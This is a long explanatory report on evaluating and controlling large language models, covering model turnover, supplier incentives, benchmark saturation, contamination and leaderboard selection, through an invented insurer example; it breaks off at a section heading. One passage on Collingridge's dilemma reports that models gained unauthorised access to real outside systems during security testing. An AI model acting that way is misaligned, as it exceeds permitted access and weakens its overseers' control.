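# How to evaluate and control large language models while the technology and the money behind it keep changing

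## What is changing and why practices do not settle

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, and usually on examples of good answers and finished tasks, so that it can answer a question, summarise a contract or write a program. Evaluating a model means finding out how well and how safely it does a given job, and controlling it means limiting the damage when it does the job badly. Engineers have tested and limited ordinary software for decades, but most of their methods assume that the product stays the same between testing and use. That assumption fails for language models because suppliers release new ones every few weeks and customers put them to new kinds of work. The companies that publish the models' test scores also sell the models.

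### The terms

Take an invented insurer that receives letters from customers about claims and cancellations and wants software to answer them.

The *model* is the trained network a supplier offers under a name and version, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On its own it cannot access the insurer's policies or send a letter. The insurer adds written instructions, a store of policy documents, a program that looks up customer numbers and a clerk who reads the drafts. The model and these additions together form the *system*, which is what the customer deals with.

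An *agent* is a system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal, with little human direction between steps. The assistant is an agent if it looks up the claim, writes to the garage for a missing invoice, approves the payment and tells the customer, but not if it only drafts a reply and waits for the clerk. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a budget. In this example, the harness passes each letter to the model, runs the searches the model requests and stops the work after a fixed number of steps.

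An *evaluation* is a planned test that answers a stated question. For example, the insurer might give the assistant old letters with known answers and count how often it gets the cancellation date right. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Every model gets the same items, and none of them cover this insurer's cancellation terms. A *control* is any measure that limits, checks or stops what a system does, such as requiring a clerk to sign off on payments above a set amount.

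Mixing up these terms leads to bad purchases. A supplier's score usually comes from running the model in the supplier's own harness, but the insurer will run the same model in a different harness, on different material, with a clerk at the end of the process.

### How fast the models turn over

The most quoted figure on the speed of change comes from Vercel, which hosts web applications and runs a gateway that gives its customers access to many suppliers' models. In November 2026, *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported from Vercel's data that models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old.

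"Half-life" could mean the time in which a model loses half its share of traffic, or the age below which half of all traffic falls. Anyone planning by the number should check Vercel's definition. If old models lose the same fraction of their share each week, both readings give the same result. After *t* weeks, 2^(−*t*/6) of traffic still runs on models that were available at the start. That leaves 37% after two months, so 63% would run on newer models, which fits "most". After six months it would leave 5%.

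An earlier measurement suggests slower turnover. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that 81% of July's tokens (the word fragments suppliers use to measure and bill for text) ran on models that had not been on the gateway six months before. The other 19% corresponds to a half-life of about eleven weeks. Turnover may have sped up by November, or the two figures may measure different things.

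A model's share can also fall without any customers leaving, because total token volume on the gateway is growing. It grew 59% in July alone. This is roughly what happened to the older Kimi models when the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. By the last week of the month, K3 was processing 82% of all Kimi tokens, but the volume of the older models had fallen only slightly.

Teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July provide better evidence of switching. Three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter. Much of this may be teams routing requests among models rather than replacing one model with another, since Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume workloads use more than thirty models on average.

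These figures all describe customers of one vendor, Vercel, who can change models by editing one line. An insurer that must re-test its letters and inform a risk committee will switch more slowly. Vercel also has a commercial interest in showing frequent switching, because its gateway is more useful to people who expect to switch often. In a rough count made outside Vercel, *The AI Colander*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), finds that a leading model stays in first place for an average of 41 days. That is a similar pace, although it measures a different quantity.

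The kind of work models do has also changed. OpenRouter runs another such gateway, and its *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 through November 2026. Over that year, the share of tokens from agents rose from 19% to 79%. About 1.8 new models a day went live on the platform in 2026, or about 75 every six weeks.

OpenRouter does not see who is behind a request, so it classifies access keys by their behaviour. Each key gets a score from 0 to 1 based on seven signals, including how often it calls tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. Keys at 0.5 or above count as agentic, keys below 0.25 as human, and the rest as mixed. The average conversation in October ran to 112 turns on an agentic key but only 6 on a human one, and agentic keys called a tool in 80% of their requests, against 1% for human keys. Part of this difference results from the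 scoring itself, because tool use is one of the signals.

The 79% is a share of tokens. Agentic keys made up only 21% of requests in November and 54% of spending. The average agentic request in October carried 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a human one, largely because agents send earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step.

OpenRouter is also not the whole market, as the company points out. *State of AI*, an earlier study of OpenRouter by the venture capital firm a16z, put OpenAI's own API at about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion in the whole first week of December 2025. It has since grown to 250 trillion a week, but its customers are still people who chose a service for comparing and swapping models.

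### How a test goes out of date

Around 2023, the typical test of a language model looked like a school exam. The tester sent one question, often multiple choice, and compared the first answer with an answer key. This suited the systems of the time, where people typed a question into a chat window and read the reply.

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. They did better on the old exams, but the same model's score now varied with the number of tokens the tester let it use, so a score was incomplete unless the tester reported that limit. A tester who kept the old limit on answer length cut the working off halfway and recorded a failure. Telling a model to think step by step, which had been standard advice, adds little when its training already makes it do so.

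Agents are harder to evaluate with an exam because what matters is the payment the agent made or the record it altered, and a well-written reply is poor evidence of either. Long tasks also leave more room for error. If a model gets 99% of turns right, errors are independent and nothing repairs them, it will complete a 6-turn conversation without a mistake 94% of the time, but a 112-turn conversation only 32% of the time. To reach 94% over 112 turns, it would need to get about 99.95% of turns right. An exam of a hundred questions can hardly distinguish these two levels of accuracy, since a model at 99% will get a perfect mark more than a third of the time. Real agents notice and correct some of their errors, so 32% is not a forecast for any particular product, but the calculation shows how an agent can often fail despite a near-perfect exam result.

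Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that models saturate evaluations within months, even ones designed to stay hard for years. Those evaluations then stop distinguishing between models.

Guidance comes last because somebody has to use a test, discover what it misses and work out a better one before anyone can write a procedure, which a committee then has to approve. Suppose the insurer started drafting its testing procedure in December 2025, when agents sent a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens, and got it approved the following summer. Agents had overtaken human users by the first week of February, so a procedure based on reading single replies would have covered a minority of that traffic before it reached the committee. Official bodies take longer than insurers to issue guidance.

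None of this requires incompetence. Each step was reasonable when somebody took it.

### What the money adds

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and a leading laboratory, made its accounts public when it filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Its operating loss narrowed from $2.1 billion to $693 million. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss came from an accounting charge on convertible notes whose value had risen. Revenue for nine months reached $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026), so the third quarter brought in more than the first half.

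The commitments are larger still. EconoTimes reports $900.9 billion in committed infrastructure spending for Anthropic alone. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in October. Fortune (2026) puts capital spending on AI across the industry at roughly 2% of GDP a year.

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from investors when it sold shares in November, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares were priced at $83 and opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), so the company's value fell by roughly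 $250 billion between the opening and the close.

About 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Kharazian (2026), an economist at Ramp, a corporate spending platform that tracks what American businesses pay for AI. The median firm in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. Total spending rose only 1.65% in October. Suppliers with large commitments have to persuade a small number of heavy users that the next model is worth paying for, and a reputation for having the best model is lucrative. In July, Anthropic's tokens on Vercel's gateway cost 4.4 times the average for all other laboratories, and Anthropic received 65% of the spending there while supplying 30% of the tokens.

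Benchmark scores are among the easiest ways to build a reputation, which gives developers a reason to target them. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its better-known wording, that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

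Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. Treat a score as the sum of two parts, the ability the buyer cares about and everything else that lifts the score, such as a lucky fit between the training data and the test questions. A laboratory that trains several versions and releases the highest scorer selects for both parts at once. If the parts are independent and normally distributed, the share of a winner's lead that reflects real ability is, on average,

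var(ability) / (var(ability) + var(everything else)).

When models' abilities vary three times as widely as everything else that affects their scores, on average 90% of a lead in scores reflects a difference in ability. That share falls to 50% when the two vary equally, and to 20% when abilities vary only half as widely. Scores therefore become a worse guide to the best model as the leading models get closer in ability, even if no supplier changes its conduct.

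The gap between the leading companies has been narrowing. Ratings listed by Stanford HAI show that in March 2026 the top four were within 22 points of one another on Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two models' answers. Under the standard chess rating formula, a 22-point lead means winning about 53 contests in 100, but first place is still better advertising than fourth.

Customers provide a check, because a firm that chooses a model by its score and gets poor work can switch to another. Vercel's figures suggest that many firms change their mix of models every month. But their purchases are also a noisy signal of quality, since a model's share of traffic may rise because it is good or because it costs a sixteenth of the average. Vercel attributes the whole of July's fall in the average price per token to companies sending more of their work to cheaper models.

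### Collingridge's dilemma

The problem of when to control a technology is older than language models. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily but does not know which effects will turn out harmful. By the time the harm is clear, industry and daily life have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

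Collingridge's book gives the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem. Another example is leaded petrol. Once manufacturers had designed engines around it, removing the lead meant changing both the engines and the refineries. The book recommends decisions that are easy to reverse and arrangements that reveal mistakes early, rather than greater efforts at prediction.

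Much of this fits language models. According to Nolan, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing. It also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Anthropic learned of both only afterwards, even though it had built the models. Entrenchment is also visible in the infrastructure commitments and, on a small scale, at the insurer. Once the clerks who used to answer letters have moved to other jobs, the insurer would have to hire and train people to go back to the old way.

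Language models differ in other respects from the technologies Collingridge described, which grow old and become better understood over time. A model's successor arrives within weeks and may behave differently, so part of what users learned is out of date before they can act on it. The insurer can therefore be locked into the technology while still ignorant about it. A single supplier is also unlikely to choose to slow the pace. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

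How hard it is to control a model once it is in use also depends on how the supplier distributes it. A supplier that controls access can withdraw a model much faster than a government could have withdrawn leaded petrol. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and cut off access three days later, when a US export-control directive took effect, as Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) recounts. When access returned on 1 July, daily volume on Vercel's gateway came back almost exactly to its earlier level, though nine in ten of the teams using the model that month had never used it before.

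Developers of open-weight models publish the trained network for anyone to download. A regulator can forbid the use of these models but cannot recall the copies, however soon after release it acts. Open-weight models processed 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November, up from 31% a year earlier, though closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of the spending.

For a single customer, the model is often the easiest part of the system to change. Everything around it becomes harder to change over time, including the instructions tuned to one model's behavior, the clerks' routines, the contract, and the expectations of its own customers.

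### What changes in weeks, in years and hardly at all

The insurer depends on things that move at very different speeds.

| What the insurer depends on | Pace of change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is best for the letters | Weeks | New releases, and shifting prices among models of similar quality |
| The average price of a token | Weeks | On Vercel's gateway it rose almost 20% in May, held level in June and fell 13.6% in July |
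| Access to one particular hosted model | Weeks, sometimes days | A supplier or a government can withdraw it |
| The kind of system in use | A year or more | Agents went from a fifth to four-fifths of OpenRouter's tokens in a year |
| Contracts, approval procedures, laws and standards | Years | Each needs drafting, negotiation and consent |
| The insurer's old letters and their correct answers | Years | They change when policy terms or insurance law change |
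| The arithmetic of drawing conclusions from a sample | Hardly at all | It does not depend on what produced the answers |
| The effect of a payment ceiling outside the model | Hardly at all | It holds whichever model requests the payment, if the software enforces it |
| The seller's interest in a flattering score | Hardly at all | It comes from selling |

The insurer can influence some of these speeds. It can run its test letters on any new model if it stores them as plain text with the correct answer beside each. The same test written in one supplier's tool-calling format will last only as long as that format does.

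## Reading published scores and suppliers' claims

Nearly two new models a day appear on OpenRouter alone, so the insurer cannot run its test letters through all of them. It needs a shortlist, and most of the information for making one comes from the suppliers, usually as a bar chart published at launch that shows the new model scoring slightly above its rivals.

Two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable at all, because suppliers often publish so little about their harnesses, prompts and tools. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) discusses an example from around the start of September 2026, when Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. Readers of the published benchmarks might rank Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 first for programming agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but Marie thought the truth was more complicated.

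### Five checks on a launch chart

The first thing to check is who ran the test, and the footnotes are the place to look. Suppliers usually test their own model and often copy their rivals' numbers from the rivals' announcements, so two neighbouring bars in a chart can come from laboratories that set up the test differently. The comparison is much more reliable if one outside organisation tested every model in the same way, although whoever funds that organisation may also have an interest in the results.

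The next things to check are the harness and the budget. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with human experts, ranks agents on tasks from banking, law and consulting. Its *APEX Benchmarks* lists Anthropic's models at the "Max" setting and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at "High". Suppliers choose these names themselves, and the names do not correspond to equal amounts of computing. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. A model that solves 60% of tasks at the first try would solve 97% at least once in four tries if the tries were independent. The insurer sends each customer only one reply, so the first-try score is the relevant one.

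Even the layout of the prompt can change a score. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes an experiment by Sclar and colleagues that changed only the formatting of the questions. GPT-3.5's scores had a median spread of 6.4 points across 53 tasks. GPT-3.5 is old and newer models may vary less, but at many launches suppliers advertise a lead smaller than this.

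The third check is which rival models the supplier chose for comparison. Given the turnover Vercel reports, a chart prepared a month before launch may lack the model that matters most by the time anyone reads it. A supplier can also compare its most expensive model with a rival's cheaper one, or with its own previous model. The insurer would most like to see the model it already uses and the cheapest one that could do the work, but a company selling an expensive model has little reason to include the cheapest one.

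The fourth consideration is uncertainty. On Mercor's leaderboard for agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is first with 75.5%, give or take 4.7 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 is second with 73.5%, give or take 4.9, so the test has not established which is better. It does show that Sonnet 5.5 is better on this test than Claude Opus 5, which is fifth with 65.8%. Mercor deserves credit for publishing the margins. In a review of 445 benchmark articles, summarised by Ulurmak and Kurban, Bean and colleagues found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

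The last check, for missing results, is the hardest because the reader has to notice what was left out. Suppose a supplier compares its model with an equally good rival on twenty tests. By luck alone, its model will come out ahead on about ten, and a chart showing only those ten will make it look better than the rival. Comparing the chart with the one from the supplier's previous launch can reveal which tests were dropped, though a test may have been dropped for good reasons or because the model did badly on it. It also helps to check whether an independent tester has published the missing score.

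### When the test no longer separates the models

A chart can pass all five checks and still be useless if the test is saturated, so that the best models all score about the same.

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated fourteen months after launching it.

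The next model can gain at most 2.4 points on FrontierMath Tier 4, which has only a few dozen problems, so one more correct answer is worth about two points. The test is no longer useful for choosing among the top models. Its saturation reflects progress, though, since models could solve almost none of the problems in 2025 and can now solve nearly all of them. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath's development and has had access to many of the problems and solutions, although Epoch withholds some.

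In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common saturation is by collecting the scores of the top five models on each of 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest that anyone can expect on that test. They call it stagnation if the top models are bunched together well below that ceiling, in which case a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

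Their index compares the spread of the top scores with the uncertainty in them. Write *s*₁ for the best score, *s*₅ for the fifth best and *n* for the number of questions. The uncertainty of the gap is

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*],

and the index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.

If the five models have identical scores, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the uncertainty, the index falls towards 0. The paper classes an index of 0.7 or above as high saturation, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors, and 0.9 or above as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high.

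The formula divides by √*n*, whereas the textbook version divides by *n*. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test of 1,000 questions and the fifth scores 86%. By the textbook formula, the standard error of the gap is 1.5 points, so a four-point gap is clear evidence of a difference, and the index would be below 0.001. With √*n*, the standard error becomes 8.2 points and the index 0.79, or "high saturation". The study uses √*n* because a few of its benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions and would otherwise have dominated the results. In the study's own check with *n*, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but its "nearly half" figure depends heavily on the choice of √*n*.

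The index also uses the best observed score as the upper limit, so the index alone does not show whether models have solved a test or have all stopped improving before solving it.

According to the abstract, saturation rates increase with benchmark age. Ulurmak and Kurban, in a later survey, call the trend suggestive and decline to treat it as a law of ageing. The paper's two analyses support both statements. In a simple comparison, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that is not statistically significant. In a regression that considered age together with test size, format, popularity and other properties, age and size had the most consistent effects. The survey describes only the simple comparison, and the abstract does not mention how weak the trend in that comparison is. Some of the size effect comes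 from the index formula, which gives larger tests a smaller standard error and hence a lower index. The formula has no such built-in link to age, so the regression is evidence that age matters, although it cannot show what causes the effect.

The more useful number for a buyer is the 42.9% of recent benchmarks that were already saturated, because it shows that choosing a new benchmark is a poor safeguard against saturation.

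Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help either. In slides on the same study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list private test sets among the things that do not prevent saturation. Their data are too limited to support that claim, since only four of the benchmarks were private and 56 were public. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the saturated share of all private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. A better reason to expect secrecy to have a limited effect is that models can still get better at a task when they cannot memorise the answers. Expert-written tests did hold up better than others of similar age.

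### Answers in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. It raises the model's score without a matching rise in ability, as a leaked exam paper does for a student.

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model a real problem from a public Python project, and software tests check the fix. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 but has stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that some of the tests require details the task description leaves out. A model that saw the problem in training is more likely to know those details and pass. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and it advised other developers to stop reporting them too.

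OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*. The Decoder also suggests a possible commercial motive for retiring the benchmark, because a contaminated test can inflate rivals' scores, especially those of open-weight models. The finding is more believable because OpenAI's own model was among the three. But OpenAI is also building non-public replacements, and outsiders will find it harder to check scores on a private test that OpenAI wrote.

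In the meantime OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI has since examined this benchmark as well. Such a fast rise in the pass rate could come from better models, leaked tasks or both, and a buyer cannot tell which from the scores alone.

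A tester can look for contamination in several ways, depending on how much access the supplier gives. The most direct is to search the training data for the test questions, but hardly anyone outside the supplier can do this for a commercial model. A search for identical strings misses reworded questions, so one tool, LLM Decontaminator, uses a language model to look for passages with the same meaning.

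If the supplier reveals the probability the model assigned to each token, a tester can check whether a passage was in the training data by looking at its least probable tokens, a method called Min-K% Prob. Text that was not in the training data nearly always includes a few very improbable tokens, so if even the lowest probabilities are fairly high, the passage was probably in the training data. The method is less reliable when the training data contained a paraphrase of the passage.

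A tester who can see only a model's answers has to rely on comparison. ConStat, for instance, checks whether a model does better on a benchmark than its results on a reference test would predict. The clearest such experiment came from Scale AI, which wrote a new set of school mathematics problems, GSM1K, to match the style and difficulty of the popular GSM8K. Some versions of the Phi and Mistral models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while some leading models did about equally well on both sets. Ulurmak and Kurban add that the size of the drop correlated with signs in the models' probabilities that they had seen GSM8K.

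The drop differed so much from model to model that a buyer cannot correct for contamination by subtracting the same few points from every score. "No contamination detected" means only that a check using one method, with one level of access, found no contamination, so the score may still be contaminated.

### Choosing which results to show

Arena, which ranks models by public votes, seems well protected against leaked answers because visitors type their own questions and there is no answer key. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that large suppliers could still gain an advantage by choosing which results to show. Several of them worked for Cohere, a developer whose models Arena also ranks.

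"The Leaderboard Illusion" studied about two million contests on Chatbot Arena between 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena let some suppliers test models privately before release and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants in the months before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimates that Google received 19.2% of all the data from Arena's contests and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related automated test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

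Private testing raises the top score even if all the variants are equally good. On average, the highest of 27 equally good entries will score about two standard errors too high. If each rating has a standard error of 8 points, that is 16 points, or about three-quarters of the gap between first and fourth place in March 2026.

Arena's operators replied that they publish a rating only for the model a supplier releases, and that new votes keep coming in after release, so a lucky private result does not last. They said any provider could submit models for private testing, and they disputed several of the paper's counts. They also pointed out that the jump to 49.9% came from a test in which a model, rather than people, judged the answers.

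The first reply is a good answer to the 16-point bonus, because new votes will gradually remove it. But a supplier that tries 27 variants also learns which style Arena's voters like, and new votes won't remove that advantage. The reply about access is also weaker than it sounds, because a small developer may be free to submit 27 variants but unable to afford to train them.

In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on Arena for Llama 4 Maverick, but voters had seen an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. Arena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it tightened its own rules. An insurer reading any leaderboard should therefore check the listed name and version to confirm that it can buy that exact model.

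### Whether a ranking carries over

The insurer could ignore the scores and look only at how the models rank. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues from the image-recognition tests of the 2010s that the ranking was the valuable part. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, mostly ranked in the same order on the far larger ImageNet, and ImageNet's ranking held on many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs on it from scratch, they got the same ranking. Accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

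In the ImageNot experiment, every design learned from the same data. Each supplier of language models, however, trains on its own collection, mostly from the internet, and nobody outside knows how much of it resembles the test. Hardt accepts that this undermines the argument when it is applied to language models, because a worse model may score higher after training on more material that resembles the test.

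Combining many tests into one ranking adds another difficulty, because adding other models can reverse the order of two models that haven't changed. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests out of three, and the ranking averages their places. A averages 1.33 and B 1.67, so A leads. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tests but land between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth place on that test, which raises its average to 2, so B leads. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Hardt considered benchmarks fundamentally broken but still possible to fix.

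Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested the cramming explanation. They ranked 61 open-weight models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after giving every model the same extra training on examples from each benchmark, which produced 1,464 separately trained models. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

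Without the extra training, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. That is low, given that the largest models were 200 times the size of the smallest. Agreement was little better among benchmarks on the same subject, with an average τ of 0.55 in mathematics. After the extra training, the overall average rose to 0.76, or 88% of model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The mathematics average rose to 0.84.

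This supports Hardt's account of why language-model rankings conflict, at least for smaller models on mostly multiple-choice tests. No model in the study had more than 14 billion parameters, and none worked as an agent. The method also needs training examples, which many newer benchmarks lack, and permission to train the model, which some commercial suppliers do not readily give.

An insurer that rents a model through a supplier's service will usually have to use it as supplied, so unequal preparation no longer makes the comparison unfair. If one supplier happened to train on thousands of insurance letters, the insurer benefits. But preparing a model for a public benchmark prepares it for a different task. If rankings on the insurer's letters agree with a public benchmark's rankings about as well as those 24 benchmarks agreed with one another, the benchmark will put two or three of the ten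 possible pairs among five candidates in the wrong order. More pairs will probably be reversed if the candidates are similar in quality, because the study included models that were very far apart.

Zhang and colleagues found one shortcut that avoids retraining, but it won't help here. Among models that had only learned to predict text, those that predicted new text better usually ranked higher after the extra training (τ of 0.78). For models also trained to follow instructions, the kind the insurer would rent, τ fell to 0.51.

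Public rankings are therefore useful mainly for ruling models out. A model that trails badly on several unrelated tests is unlikely to be the best at answering letters. The order of the few models near the top is weak evidence, so the insurer needs its own test to choose among them. If it plans to train an open-weight model on old letters, it can give each candidate the same training before comparing them, as Zhang and colleagues did.

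### Other places to get a score

Artificial Analysis is the best-known independent tester. It runs many models through the same set of tests and combines the results in an index. It sells subscriptions and private testing to customers that include AI developers, so it has a conflict of interest, though a weaker one than a supplier has.

Its index also changes over time. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the current index and fourteen "legacy" ones, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which appeared in many earlier launch charts. Dropping outdated tests is sensible, but a score from last spring and one from this month may be based on different questions, so anyone quoting the index should give the edition. Three of the nine current tests cover office work, which is closer to the insurer's business than coding and science are, so the separate results are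 more useful to it than the total score.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit funded largely by philanthropic grants, runs a smaller dashboard. It tests all models on SWE-Bench Pro with the same setup, according to the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, so readers don't have to compare scores produced by different laboratories. The same setup doesn't correct any flaws in the questions, which come from Scale AI, a company that sells training data to model developers and in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025.

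Arena began as a university project at Berkeley and is now a company. It sells evaluation services to the developers it ranks, and its investors include a16z, which also holds shares in OpenAI. Its votes are useful evidence of what people like to read, and they come from fresh questions that no supplier can memorise. But a voter can prefer a warm, well-organised letter that gives the wrong cancellation date, and usually can't tell that the date is wrong. The insurer might use Arena to choose between two models that are equally accurate on its own letters.

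Governments have less interest in which model scores best. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a taxpayer-funded blind-testing programme in July 2026. Outside organisations contribute data that they have kept private, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard that reports uncertainty alongside the scores. Suppliers still decide whether to enter, so a model's absence from the leaderboard means little.

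At present the programme is too small to help most buyers. It started with three tests and results from one model, and it will accept very few additions in its first phase. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes first tests in which models analyse images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tasks have little to do with insurance letters, and NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. A more interesting option for the insurer is to take part as a data provider. NIST would then measure leading models on the insurer's own material, and the insurer would not have to run the test itself. The insurer would first have to establish that it may hand over customers' letters, and NIST would then have to select it.

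Blind tests of commercial models are hard to arrange because the supplier receives any secret questions sent to its service, and it risks losing the trained network if it hands over the model for the tester to run privately. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot that hides the questions from the supplier and the model from the tester, in what *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes as a cryptographically secure environment. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, according to *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026), a small model that was already well behind Google's best. The supplier organised this pilot itself, but the arrangement could let an outside tester reuse secret questions without revealing them. Until such a service is generally available, the insurer should assume that any letter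 it sends to a hosted model has left its own systems, and read what the contract allows the supplier to do with it.

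## Choosing what to measure and building a private test set

A private test is worth building only if its result could change a decision, so the insurer should write the decision down first. If it would buy the cheapest model whatever the result, it doesn't need the test. Suppose its assistant will sort incoming customer letters into queues and draft the replies, a clerk will read every draft, and three models are on the shortlist. The insurer could then ask which of the three to start with in January, and whether that model is accurate enough to use at all. These questions are more useful than "How good are these models?" because the tester can work out from them which letters to collect and which mistakes matter.

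### From the decision to a definition

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the government testing bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out three steps for testers: establish why the evaluation is happening, define what it should measure, and check that the test measures it. The guide is for people choosing among existing benchmarks, but the steps also work for someone building a test. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a four-stage method for designing a test around an organisation's own objectives.

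The purpose even affects the choice of score. The International Network gives the example of a hiring tool, where one employer worries about overlooking good candidates and another about letting weak ones through. The insurer has the same choice with cancellations. If the assistant files a cancellation under general correspondence, the customer may go on paying for a policy they tried to end, whereas filing a general enquiry under cancellations wastes a minute of a clerk's time. A single accuracy figure gives both mistakes the same weight, so the insurer should count them separately.

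The rest fits on one page.

| Item | What the insurer writes down |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose one of three models for January, or keep the present process |
| Ability | Given a letter and the customer's policy record, pick the queue an experienced clerk would pick, and draft a reply with the correct dates, amounts and next steps |
| Parts to score separately | Sorting and drafting |
| Why these tasks | They are real letters, and the assistant will do the same work on new ones |
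| Comparison | Clerks' own results on the same letters |
| Left out | Phone calls, handwritten letters, letters not in English, disputes that run over several letters |

Sorting and drafting need separate scores because a letter in the wrong queue will usually get the wrong reply, so an end-to-end test would count a sorting mistake as a drafting mistake. To measure drafting alone, the tester can run the letters again with the correct queue supplied. The clerks' results matter because a score of 94% would be an improvement if clerks score 90% but a decline if they score 98%. The last row is there in case somebody later proposes using the assistant on phone transcripts because "it passed the test".

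### A bias test that may measure reasoning

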